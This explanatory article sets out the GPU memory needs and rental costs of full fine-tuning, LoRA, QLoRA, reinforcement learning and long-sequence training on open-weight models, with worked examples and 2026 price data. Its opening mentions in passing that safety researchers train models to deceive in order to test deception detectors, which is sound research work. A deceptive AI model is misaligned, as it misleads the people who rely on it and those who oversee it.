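# GPU memory and cost of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on open-weight models

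## What a fine-tuning run does and what a GPU-hour costs

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network already trained for general use. For large language models, the starting point is often an open-weight model, whose parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) anyone can download and train further. AI safety researchers outside the large laboratories depend on such models. They may train a model to deceive in order to test a method of detecting deception, or train a harmful behaviour away and measure how much of it comes back. The training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of multiplications in parallel, and most researchers rent them by the hour. The size of an experiment therefore depends on how much GPU memory the run needs at any one moment and how many GPU-hours it takes in total, where a GPU-hour is one GPU running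 for one hour.

### One training step

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats one step hundreds or thousands of times, each time on a small batch of examples.

The step begins with the forward pass. The batch's tokens go through the model's layers, which are mostly matrix multiplications, and at each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss then measures the model's error as a single number. In ordinary fine-tuning, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The value of −log p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 3.0 when p is 0.05.

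The backward pass then applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first to compute a gradient for each parameter. The gradient is how fast, and in which direction, the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. For a layer that computes y = Wx, the gradient for W is the gradient for y multiplied by the transpose of x, the input that the layer received during the forward pass. Intermediate results like x therefore have to stay in memory until the backward pass reaches their layer.

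Last, the optimizer changes the parameters. Most language-model training uses Adam or a close variant, which holds two running averages for each parameter w with gradient g. Leaving out a small correction for the earliest steps, the update is:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares, used to keep a parameter with consistently large gradients from moving much further than the rest. The learning rate η sets the step size, β₁ and β₂ set how much weight older gradients get in the averages, and ε prevents division by zero.

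Fine-tuning keeps the weights, the gradients and the optimizer state in GPU memory. The optimizer state consists of m, v and usually a 32-bit copy of the weights, because many small updates would be lost to rounding in 16-bit numbers. All of these grow with the number of parameters, and full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter. Activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, grow with the number of tokens in the batch, so a run that fits in memory with short chat messages can run out on long documents. Training software can discard most activations and recompute them during the backward pass, which saves memory but increases computation by roughly a third.

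The computation needed for fine-tuning is easy to estimate from the model's size and the number of training tokens. The forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and the backward pass takes about four. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a million tokens therefore takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 million, or 4.8 × 10¹⁶, operations. An H100, the Nvidia GPU commonly used as the unit in this field, has a peak of just under 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that peak, a reasonable rate for a real run, the job takes two minutes of GPU time. For small datasets of short examples, memory is therefore a limit far more often than time is.

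### What the kinds of training generate and store

In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher supplies prompts and the responses the model should give, and the loss usually covers only the response tokens. All the text exists before the run starts, so the model doesn't generate any, and memory holds only the items already described.

Preference tuning trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and measures both changes against a frozen copy of the original model. Here too the responses can be collected in advance, so the run doesn't have to generate text. But each example contains two responses, and the frozen copy takes up extra memory unless the researcher computes its probabilities beforehand and stores only those.

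At each step of reinforcement learning, the model generates several new outputs, called rollouts, for each prompt, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a second neural network, or a program that checks a mathematical answer or tests a piece of code. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring rollouts and lowers it in low-scoring ones. Generation is slow because the model produces a rollout one token at a time, with a separate pass for each. To avoid reprocessing earlier tokens on every pass, the software stores their attention keys and values in a KV cache, which grows with the length and number of rollouts. Many set-ups also hold another copy of the weights in a separate program built for fast generation, and refresh that copy after each update. Some methods add a reference model, a reward model, or a value model that estimates the expected score. With long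 reasoning, generating the rollouts can take most of the GPU-hours, and their length may change during training, so a researcher cannot calculate the cost from the dataset as in supervised fine-tuning.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the memory needed for any of these kinds of training. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses W′ = W + (α/r)BA. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The researcher chooses the rank r, often between 8 and 64, and α is a constant that scales the change. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million, or under 1%, and only those need gradients and optimizer state. The frozen weights still take up memory, and activation memory shrinks much less. LoRA saves further memory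 in preference tuning, because the model with A and B switched off is the original model and can serve as the reference without a second copy.

### GPUs and nodes

An H100 has 80 GB of memory. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed and 141 GB. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation includes the B200, with about 180 GB, and the B300, with up to 288 GB. Cloud companies usually install these GPUs in nodes, which are servers of eight GPUs with very fast links between them. An H100 can send about 450 GB per second to other GPUs in its node, while the usual network connection between nodes carries about 50 GB per second for each GPU. A model that fits in one node avoids this slower connection. If the model needs more than one node, the researcher has to get them at the same time, in the same data centre and on a fast network.

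### Three prices for the same hour

Rent for these machines depends on the terms. A posted on-demand rate is the price a cloud company offers to anyone who wants a machine now and may give it back after an hour. A one-year contract costs less per hour, but the customer pays for every hour of the year, used or not. Market indexes combine many prices into one figure, and they differ in which prices they include. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised on-demand rate across 36 listings was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

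The most recent set of index prices for all four GPUs comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), for 28 November. The table puts them beside the on-demand rates in Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing*, the list of a company that specialises in renting out GPUs. (The trade calls such companies neoclouds, to distinguish them from hyperscalers such as Amazon and Microsoft.)

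| GPU | Memory | Node of eight | EconoTimes, 28 Nov 2026 | Nebius, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 640 GB | $2.95 | $4.50 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | $6.88 | $5.40 |
| B200 | about 180 GB | about 1,440 GB | $9.52 | $8.50 |
| B300 | up to 288 GB | up to 2,304 GB | $10.85 | $9.50 |

A researcher would choose differently depending on which column they used. At index prices, two H100s, with 160 GB between them, cost $5.90 an hour, less than a single H200. At the posted rates, the same pair costs $9.00 and the H200 costs $5.40. Oddly, three of the posted rates are below the index. *The Great GPU Shortage*, an account of the rental market by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a likely explanation. Providers change on-demand prices only occasionally, and the share of machines in use changes in between. A low posted price may therefore mean that no machine is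 available.

Nebius also rents preemptible machines, which it can take back at any time. Prices start at $0.79 per H100 hour and can change every 15 minutes. These machines suit a run that saves its state often and can tolerate interruptions.

### The shortage of 2026

The price of renting an H100 mostly fell for two years. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the firm's composite index at $6.62 in the second half of 2023 and $2.79 in July 2025. One-year H100 contracts then rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, and by April the usual range was $2.10 to $2.70. Most people in the market had expected prices to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived.

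SemiAnalysis traces the rise to both demand and supply. Coding agents, image and video generation and the spread of open-weight models all increased the amount of text and media that GPUs had to produce. Memory chips became so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped new installations. AI laboratories renewed their leases on old H100 clusters, which kept those machines off the market. The shortage of new chips then spread to older ones. In the month to 7 September, the H100 price on Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, rose from $2.69 to $3.28. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, links this increase to firms that could not get enough Blackwell chips. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*, reported that Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia GPU models by 17 to 21% from 1 October.

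In early 2026, small tenants had more trouble renting GPUs than these prices suggest. On-demand machines are largely what remains after the long contracts, and the tenants who had them were keeping them. When SemiAnalysis looked for eight nodes of H100s or H200s (64 GPUs), half the providers it asked had sold out completely. Some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single nodes. Providers could choose their customers, and they preferred those who would sign for a year or more and pay part of the rent in advance. A research group that wants eight nodes for one week is a less attractive customer, and it also needs all eight free at once on the same network. SemiAnalysis' composite index stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from January to March, even though on-demand H100s sold out during that time.

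The market loosened in late November. SpaceX, which rents out GPUs on a large scale, cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers pay (SpaceX资讯, 2026, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*). Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that deployments of up to about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper and some tightly connected clusters more expensive (EconoTimes, 2026, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*). A safety experiment on eight nodes is small by that measure but needs the tight connections, so it is hard to tell which trend applies to it. By 4 December, some start-ups were reselling capacity they could not use, and the prices of certain long leases had fallen by 30 to 40% within weeks, while the main indexes held roughly steady (Faisal, 2026, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much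 GPU Power*). The composite index also moved little when machines ran out in the spring, so its steadiness in December is weak evidence that conditions for small tenants have stayed the same.

### The working price

The cost of a run follows from one formula:

cost = number of GPUs × hours × price per GPU-hour

The worked examples below use $3 per H100 GPU-hour, close to the November index. At that price, one H100 for ten hours costs $30, and an eight-GPU node for a day costs 8 × 24 × $3 = $576. At Nebius's posted rate, every figure would be 50% higher.

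For most research groups, one-year contracts are a worse deal than their hourly rate suggests. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, an eight-GPU node costs 8 × 8,760 × $2.35, or about $165,000 for the year, with about $41,000 due upfront at the usual 25% prepayment. The contract is cheaper than renting on demand at $3 only if the GPUs are busy more than 78% of the time. If the on-demand rate is $4.50, the threshold falls to 52%. Few groups that run experiments in bursts, with weeks of analysis in between, will reach 78%.

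The hours in the formula are rental hours, which always exceed training hours because they include time spent downloading the model, debugging a failed first attempt, and testing the finished model. Storage costs extra, but little by comparison. Keeping 1,000 GiB of saved models on Nebius's shared file system costs $80 a month, less than renting a node for four hours at $3 per GPU-hour.

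## One 8B and one 70B model under full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA

The number of GPUs in the cost formula depends mainly on how many bytes the training software keeps for each parameter. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley et al., 2019), a Microsoft paper on fitting large models into GPU memory, counts these bytes for Adam in mixed precision. In this common set-up, the forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers for speed, and the optimizer uses 32-bit numbers.

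| Item | Bytes per parameter | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB | 280 GB |
| Running averages m and v, 32-bit | 8 | 64 GB | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |

The 8B model needs two H100s, which leaves 32 GB for activations and everything else. The 70B model would fill 14 H100s with no room for activations, so in practice it takes two full nodes, at $48 an hour. A node of eight H200s has 1,128 GB, only 8 GB more than the 70B model needs before activations. A node of eight B200s has about 320 GB to spare and avoids the slow connection between nodes, but it costs about $76 an hour at the late-November index price.

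The usual rule of thumb is still 16 bytes per parameter. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) uses it to estimate 128 GB for an 8B model. The figure depends on settings. Software that keeps gradients in 32 bits needs 18 bytes per parameter, while training entirely in 16 bits needs only 8 but risks losing small updates to rounding.

### Sharding, 8-bit optimizers and offload

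Adding GPUs does not by itself make room for a larger model. In ordinary data-parallel training, every GPU holds all 16 bytes per parameter and works on different examples, and the GPUs average their gradients after each step. ZeRO removes this duplication by giving each GPU one share, or shard, of the data to look after. It has three stages. Stage 1 shards the optimizer state, stage 2 also shards the gradients, and stage 3 also shards the weights. With P parameters and N GPUs, each GPU then holds:

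| Method | Bytes per GPU | 8B on 8 GPUs | 70B on 16 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharding | 16P | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Stage 1 | 4P + 12P/N | 44 GB | 333 GB |
| Stage 2 | 2P + 14P/N | 30 GB | 201 GB |
| Stage 3 | 16P/N | 16 GB | 70 GB |

The 70B model fits on 80 GB cards only with ZeRO stage 3. PyTorch, the software library behind most open-weight training, has its own version of stage 3, called fully sharded data parallel (FSDP).

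Stages 1 and 2 send no more data between GPUs than ordinary data-parallel training does. Stage 3 sends 1.5 times as much, because each GPU has to collect the missing weights layer by layer in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, discarding them after use. For a 70B model, each GPU moves about 3 × 140 GB, or 420 GB, at every step. That takes about a second over the links inside an H100 node, regardless of batch size. Computing a batch of 16,000 tokens on 16 H100s also takes about a second. Software can overlap the transfer with the computation, but with small batches or a slow network, the GPUs will still have to wait for data.

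An 8-bit optimizer stores m and v in one byte each instead of four, which cuts the total from 16 bytes per parameter to 10. The 8B model then needs 80 GB, and the 70B model needs 700 GB, which fits in one H200 node. The extra conversions happen only once per step, so they take little time. Dropping the 32-bit copy of the weights as well reduces the total to 6 bytes per parameter, or 420 GB for the 70B model, which fits in a single H100 node. PyTorch's *Memory Optimization Overview* describes an option that also saves gradient memory by updating each parameter as soon as its gradient is ready and then freeing the gradient. This option works only on a single GPU and is a poor fit for runs that add up gradients over several small batches before each update.

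Offloading moves data to the server's main memory, which is much larger and cheaper than GPU memory. With the optimizer state there, the GPUs keep 4 bytes per parameter, or 280 GB for the 70B model, and main memory must hold the other 840 GB. At every step, the GPUs send gradients to main memory and receive the new weights over a comparatively slow connection. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier work in which such transfers took up to half of the training time.

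The documentation of torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, reports measurements from full fine-tuning of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B on eight A100s (the generation before the H100). Peak memory was only 13.9 GiB (14.9 GB) per GPU. That is less than one-eighth of the size of the 16-bit weights, so the run must have offloaded some of the weights as well. It processed 1,568 tokens per second, while a LoRA run on the same hardware processed 3,497, about 2.2 times as many. LoRA's lighter arithmetic can explain a factor of about 1.5, and offloading probably explains much of the rest.

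### What LoRA adds to the frozen weights

Under LoRA, each frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes of its 16-bit weight, and each adapter parameter (an entry in A or B) takes the full 16 bytes. A weight matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs gets r(d_in + d_out) adapter parameters at rank r.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with seven weight matrices. In the four attention matrices, d_in + d_out is 8,192, 5,120, 5,120 and 8,192. In each of the three feed-forward matrices it is 18,432. The sum is 81,920 per layer, or 2.62 million for all 32 layers at rank 1. The output matrix, which turns the last layer's result into a score for each of 128,256 possible tokens, adds another 0.13 million. Multiplying by the rank gives:

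| Rank | Adapter parameters | Share of the model | Adapter memory | Total with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 million | 0.03% | 0.04 GB | 16.1 GB |
| 32 | 88 million | 1.1% | 1.4 GB | 17.5 GB |
| 256 | 705 million | 8.8% | 11.3 GB | 27.3 GB |

These counts agree with the rounded counts of 3 million at rank 1 and 0.70 billion at rank 256 in *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning as a service. Many set-ups leave out the output matrix, which lowers the count by about 5%.

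Below about rank 32, lowering the rank saves almost no memory because the frozen weights take up nearly all of it. At rank 256, the adapter uses a significant amount of memory. For Llama 3.1 70B, the same method gives 419 million adapter parameters at rank 32, or 6.7 GB on top of 140 GB of frozen weights. Two H100s can hold that with only 13 GB to spare between them, so four would be more comfortable.

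Adapters also save disk space, which matters in a study that trains dozens of variants of one model. A rank-32 adapter for the 8B model takes about 176 MB in 16-bit numbers, compared with 16 GB for a fully fine-tuned copy.

### Why LoRA needs about two-thirds of the arithmetic

Thinking Machines derive LoRA's saving in computation from a single N × N weight matrix W and a single token. A multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition. Full fine-tuning does three things with the matrix:

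- The forward pass computes y = Wx, which takes N² multiply-adds.
- The backward pass multiplies the gradient for y by the transpose of W, to get the gradient for x that the layer below needs. This takes another N².
- The backward pass also computes the gradient for W, which takes a third N².

The total is 3N². LoRA skips the gradient for W, but it still has to compute the gradient for x, because there are adapters in the layers below. The adapter matrices A and B have NR entries each at rank R, and all three operations apply to both, which adds 2 × 3NR. The ratio of LoRA to full fine-tuning is therefore:

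(2N² + 6NR) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2R/N

For N = 4,096, the ratio is 0.68 at rank 32 and 0.79 at rank 256. Recomputing activations adds a second forward pass to both methods, which raises the ratio to 3/4 + 2R/N. The derivation also leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens. LoRA does not reduce this computation, which grows quickly with the length of the text.

In torchtune's measurements on a single A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB, Llama 3.1 8B trained at 4,699 tokens per second with LoRA and 2,579 with full fine-tuning. LoRA was 1.8 times as fast, a larger speedup than the derivation gives, perhaps because full fine-tuning must also update 8 billion parameters at every step. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that LoRA adds computation in both training and inference, most noticeably on a single GPU, and that it saves time mainly by reducing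 traffic between GPUs. The adapters do add work in the forward pass, but LoRA still trained faster on the A6000, where there was no traffic between GPUs to reduce.

### How QLoRA stores a weight in about four bits

With LoRA, the frozen weights take up nearly all the memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni et al., 2023) shrinks them to about a quarter of their size with a 4-bit format and adds a safeguard against running out of memory.

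The format, 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4), is designed for trained weights, which roughly follow a normal distribution around zero. The software splits each matrix into blocks of 64 weights and divides every weight by the largest absolute value in its block, so that all weights lie between −1 and 1. It then rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 fixed levels and stores that level's 4-bit index. The levels are close together near zero, where most weights are (−0.091, 0, 0.080), and far apart at the ends (0.723, 1). If the largest absolute value in a block is 0.08, a weight of 0.02 is scaled to 0.25 and rounded to 0.246, which the software later converts back to 0.0197.

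Each block of 64 weights also needs a 32-bit scaling constant, which adds half a bit per weight. Double quantization compresses these constants to 8 bits each and adds one 32-bit constant for every 256 of them. This reduces the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight, so each weight takes 4.127 bits, or 0.516 bytes. On a 65B model, double quantization saves about 3 GB.

Each time a layer runs, the software converts its 4-bit weights back to 16 bits, does the multiplication in 16 bits, and discards the 16-bit copy. Gradients flow through the frozen weights to the adapters, which stay in 16 bits or more.

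An unusually long batch can briefly push GPU memory use over the limit and crash the run. A paged optimizer guards against this by moving the optimizer state to main memory when GPU memory runs out and bringing it back for the update. Dettmers and colleagues saw no slowdown for a 65B model at a batch size of 16, but they did not measure how much time paging takes when long batches are common.

In 2023 this was a large step. Fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 65B in 16 bits took more than 780 GB, and QLoRA brought it below 48 GB, the size of one workstation GPU. (The older figure is 12 bytes per parameter, which is what Adam needs without the 32-bit copy of the weights.)

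### What a 4-bit base costs in quality and speed

Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of quality from QLoRA's 4-bit NF4 format. Across LLaMA models from 7B to 65B and two training sets, average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was 53.1% with NF4 and 53.0% with 16-bit LoRA. They could compare QLoRA with full fine-tuning only on models of up to 3B parameters.

Recent work on supervised fine-tuning mostly finds that QLoRA scores close to 16-bit LoRA. In *AQLoRA*, Islam (2026) trained six models with 1.4B to 14B parameters on questions about everyday situations. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA scored 88.8% and 16-bit LoRA 89.0%, and the methods were within half a point on school mathematics. The gap was wider on Llama-3.2-3B, where QLoRA scored 83.3% and LoRA 84.0%.

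The evidence is less reassuring for reinforcement learning. *QeRL* (2025) reports that, after training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.0% with an NF4 base and 88.1% with a 16-bit one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 3B model scored 76.1% with both. *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that QLoRA needed a higher learning rate, and attributes this to noise from rounding. But LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning even on 16-bit weights, so rounding may not be the reason.

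Quantization changes a model before training starts, and in a safety experiment that change matters as much as the final score. Converting Qwen2.5-7B to NF4 lowered its GSM8K score from 76.3% to 70.5% without any training. Comparing a QLoRA-trained model with the original 16-bit model therefore measures the effects of quantization and training together. The proper baseline is the untrained model in the same 4-bit format.

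QLoRA's loss of speed is clearer than its loss of quality. It runs slower than LoRA because the software has to convert the weights on every pass. In torchtune's measurements on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU with 24 GB, QLoRA ran at 78% of LoRA's speed on Llama 3.1 8B. Islam found 16-bit LoRA 17 to 42% faster than QLoRA on a V100, a much older data-centre GPU. Keeping a fifth of the layers in 16 bits won back about 5%, and the choice of layers made no measurable difference to accuracy. In *QeRL*'s reinforcement learning experiments on one H100, QLoRA ran at 0.7 to 0.9 times LoRA's speed. NVFP4, a newer 4-bit format from Nvidia, ran at 1.2 to 1.5 times LoRA's speed in the same tests and scored 88.5% on GSM8K with the 7B model, so the slowdown comes from QLoRA's NF4 format and its software, not from 4-bit storage itself.

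The table shows how these speeds affect the cost of training a 70B model on 10 million tokens. It assumes that H100s run at 40% of their peak throughput, activations are recomputed, communication between GPUs takes no time, and QLoRA runs at 78% of LoRA's speed.

| Method | H100s | GPU-hours | Training time | Training cost | Each extra hour of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 | 3.9 | 15 minutes | $12 | $48 |
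| LoRA | 4 | 2.9 | 44 minutes | $9 | $12 |
| QLoRA | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 hours | $11 | $3 |

Training costs nearly the same under all three methods. The methods differ in the cost of rental hours outside training, which is 16 times as high on two nodes as on one GPU, and in the difficulty of finding 16 connected GPUs. Where 16-bit LoRA fits in memory, as it does for an 8B model on any H100, QLoRA only makes the run slower.

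### Memory for five model sizes

The next table applies the same counts to models from 8B to a trillion parameters and **excludes activations**. Adapters are assumed to have 1% as many parameters as the model, which is about right for rank 32 at 8B and too high for the largest models. QLoRA is assumed to store every frozen weight in 4.127 bits. The number in brackets is the fewest H100s with that much memory, and a real run needs more.

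| Model | Full fine-tuning, 16 bytes | LoRA, 2.16 bytes | QLoRA, 0.68 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 128 GB (2) | 17 GB (1) | 5 GB (1) |
| 32B | 512 GB (7) | 69 GB (1) | 22 GB (1) |
| 70B | 1,120 GB (14) | 151 GB (2) | 47 GB (1) |
| 405B | 6,480 GB (81) | 875 GB (11) | 274 GB (4) |
| 1T | 16,000 GB (200) | 2,160 GB (27) | 676 GB (9) |

Engineers at the data company Snowflake reached the same 6.5 TB when they planned to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B on one node of eight H100s. Even stage 3 sharding would have left 0.8 TB on each GPU, ten times what an H100 holds, so they turned to LoRA. LoRA alone does not make the model fit on the node, because the frozen weights take 810 GB in 16 bits and the node has 640 GB.

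Loading a model for QLoRA can take more memory than training it. Qwen3-30B-A3B occupies about 18 GB of GPU memory in 4 bits, but the software converts it from 16-bit files while loading. *What Broke & Why (2026)*, a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, advises allowing about 80 GB of disk and main memory for that step.

Torchtune's measurements for Llama 3.1 8B on the RTX 4090 can be compared with the 8B row. Peak memory with LoRA was 16.2 GiB, or 17.4 GB, almost exactly the figure in the table. The match is partly luck, since the measured peak includes activations. On the larger A6000, LoRA peaked at 32.5 GB, presumably with bigger batches. QLoRA peaked at 7.9 GB, against 5 GB in the table. More than half of the gap arises because QLoRA software usually leaves the two large vocabulary matrices in 16 bits, which adds about 1.6 GB for this model and matters less for larger ones. Full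 fine-tuning peaked at 20.3 GB, far below 128 GB. The 16-bit weights alone take 16 GB, so this run cannot have kept the gradients, the 32-bit copy and the running averages in GPU memory. It fits on a 24 GB card only with the savings described above.

Islam fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples of at most 600 tokens and measured peak memory of 19.06 GiB with LoRA and 10.04 GiB with QLoRA, a difference of 9.02 GiB (9.7 GB). Nearly all of that saving came from the weights, which take 15.2 GB in 16 bits and 5.7 GB in NF4. Activations and working memory took about 4.5 GiB under both methods.

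With longer examples, that remainder grows and the ratios in the table shrink. *QATFactory (2026)* measured a memory saving of 2.9 times from rank-16 LoRA on a 9B model with 8,000-token sequences, where the table would suggest more than 7. (The training method there also used a second model as a teacher, which takes up memory in both cases.) Working memory can also fragment the free space on a GPU. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs fail with over 30% of GPU memory still free, because the free space was in pieces too small to use. *Messing around with fine-tuning LLMs, part 6* (2024), a blog post, planned full fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B with an estimator built into DeepSpeed, the software that implements ZeRO. The estimate, which covered only weights, gradients and optimizer state, was just under 18 GiB per GPU, but the run needed 40 GiB.

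## Supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces and agent transcripts

Activations take little memory when the training examples are short chat messages. Reasoning models are different. They write out a long chain of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and one trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens. The best-known small experiment with such traces is s1. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions, each with a trace and an answer from Google's Gemini. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s:

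16 × 26/60 = 6.9 GPU-hours, or $21 at $3 per GPU-hour

Training on the whole pool of 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours and cost $1,182. The resulting model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The model trained on 1,000 examples scored 50.0%, a difference of one problem.

Similar runs have cost other groups more. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (2025) reports an attempt to reproduce s1.1, the follow-up to s1 that uses traces from DeepSeek's R1. The run took 1.66 hours on eight B200s, or 13.3 GPU-hours, which costs about $126 at the late-November index price. Its traces and settings differed from those of the original s1 run, which may explain part of the gap. The higher figure is the safer budget for repeating s1.

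With ZeRO stage 3 on 16 H100s, the weights, gradients and optimizer state of a 32B model take 32 GB per GPU, which leaves 48 GB for activations. Whether 48 GB is enough depends on the length of the traces.

### How activation memory grows with length

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, counted the bytes that each layer has to keep for the backward pass:

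bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h)

Here s is the number of tokens in an example, b is the number of examples a GPU processes at once, and h is the hidden size, the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model. The variable a is the number of attention heads, each of which compares tokens separately. The attention block accounts for 11 of the 34 bytes, the feed-forward block for 19, and the two normalization steps for 4.

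The second term comes from the attention scores, a table of s × s entries for every head. Llama-3.1-8B has a hidden size of 4,096 and 32 heads, so at 32,768 tokens this term equals 1,280, and the score tables would take 38 times as much memory as everything else. FlashAttention, the usual memory-efficient attention program, works through the scores in small blocks and never stores the whole table. That leaves the 34:

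34 × 32,768 × 1 × 4,096 = 4.56 GB per layer, or 146 GB for 32 layers

The activations for a single example therefore need more memory than the model's weights, gradients and optimizer state combined (128 GB). ZeRO does not reduce this memory, because each GPU still keeps all the activations for its own examples.

The formula describes an older layer design. Llama has smaller keys and values but a more complex feed-forward block. A similar count gives 41 bytes for Llama if the software stores every intermediate result, and 34 if it recomputes one of them, as some optimized programs do.

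The output layer adds another large item. At every position it produces a score, or logit, for each of the 128,256 possible tokens, and the software converts these to 32-bit numbers to compute the loss:

32,768 × 128,256 × 4 bytes = 16.8 GB

Snowflake's *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss computation needs about two copies of that size. The logits are fairly small next to 146 GB, and Korthikanti and colleagues treated them as negligible, but they become the largest item once recomputation has shrunk the rest.

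### Four ways to fit a long example

**Activation recomputation** should be the first memory-saving technique applied. Keeping only the input to each layer takes 2 × s × b × h bytes per layer, or 8.6 GB for all of Llama-3.1-8B at 32,768 tokens, plus 4.6 GB of working memory for the layer being recomputed. Korthikanti and colleagues found that recomputation increased the time for one layer of a 22B model by 39%, and the time for full training runs by 30 to 40%. Recomputing only the attention scores added 7%, but FlashAttention already avoids storing those.

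**A fused or chunked loss** reduces the memory needed for logits by computing them for a few thousand positions at a time, working out the loss and its gradient, and discarding them before moving to the next positions. In a memory profile by Bekman and colleagues, this lowered peak memory from 50 to 36 GiB. It adds almost no time, and Liger Kernel, a free software library, provides it for the common model families.

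**Offloading to main memory** works for the saved layer inputs as well as the optimizer state. Offloading the inputs frees only 8.6 GB at 32,768 tokens, but about 33 GB at 125,000 tokens. Main memory can then become the limit. For a 70B model with 3 million tokens spread over 32 GPUs, the saved inputs take 915 GiB on each node.

**Sequence parallelism**, also called context parallelism, splits one example across several GPUs. Most of a layer handles each token separately, so each GPU can work on its own stretch of text, but attention needs the whole text. In the Ulysses method, the GPUs exchange data just before attention so that each one has every token but only some of the attention heads, and they exchange data again afterwards. Ring attention keeps the text split and passes keys and values from GPU to GPU. Both methods compute exact attention, and Bekman and colleagues found almost identical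 loss curves with and without their set-up at 32,000 tokens. Both methods add communication between GPUs and use several GPUs for one example at a time.

The same counts show which hardware could run s1 at its full limit of 32,768 tokens. The base model has 64 layers and a hidden size of 5,120. With recomputation, the saved layer inputs take 21.5 GB, one layer's working memory takes 5.7 GB, and two copies of the logits take 40 GB.

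- Eight H200s hold 64 GB of parameters, gradients and optimizer state each. The total is 131 GB out of 141 GB, so the run just fits. *Topology of Reasoning* (2025) used exactly this hardware for s1's data, with recomputation and blocks of 32,768 tokens.
- Sixteen H100s would need 99 GB each for an example of full length, which is too much. With a fused loss they need 59 GB.
- Eight H100s need 91 GB each even with a fused loss. If all eight share each example, they need about 67 GB.

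The last option halves the number of GPUs and removes the need for a fast network between nodes.

### The longest sequences that fit

Bekman and colleagues added these methods one at a time for Llama-3.1-8B on a node of eight H100s. Their baseline already used ZeRO stage 3, recomputation, FlashAttention and an optimizer offloaded to main memory. The costs below assume $24 an hour for the node.

| Set-up | Longest example | Time per step | Cost per million tokens |
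|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32,000 | 17 seconds | $0.43 |
| + fused loss | 160,000 | 2 minutes | $0.64 |
| + sequence parallelism | 1.1 million | 9 minutes | $3.42 |
| + offload of saved inputs | 2.4 million | 44 minutes | $7.25 |
| + feed-forward block in chunks | 3.7 million | 108 minutes | $11.63 |

In the first two rows, each GPU processes its own example, and in the other rows all eight GPUs share one. The fused loss by itself allows examples five times as long, which is enough for nearly any reasoning trace.

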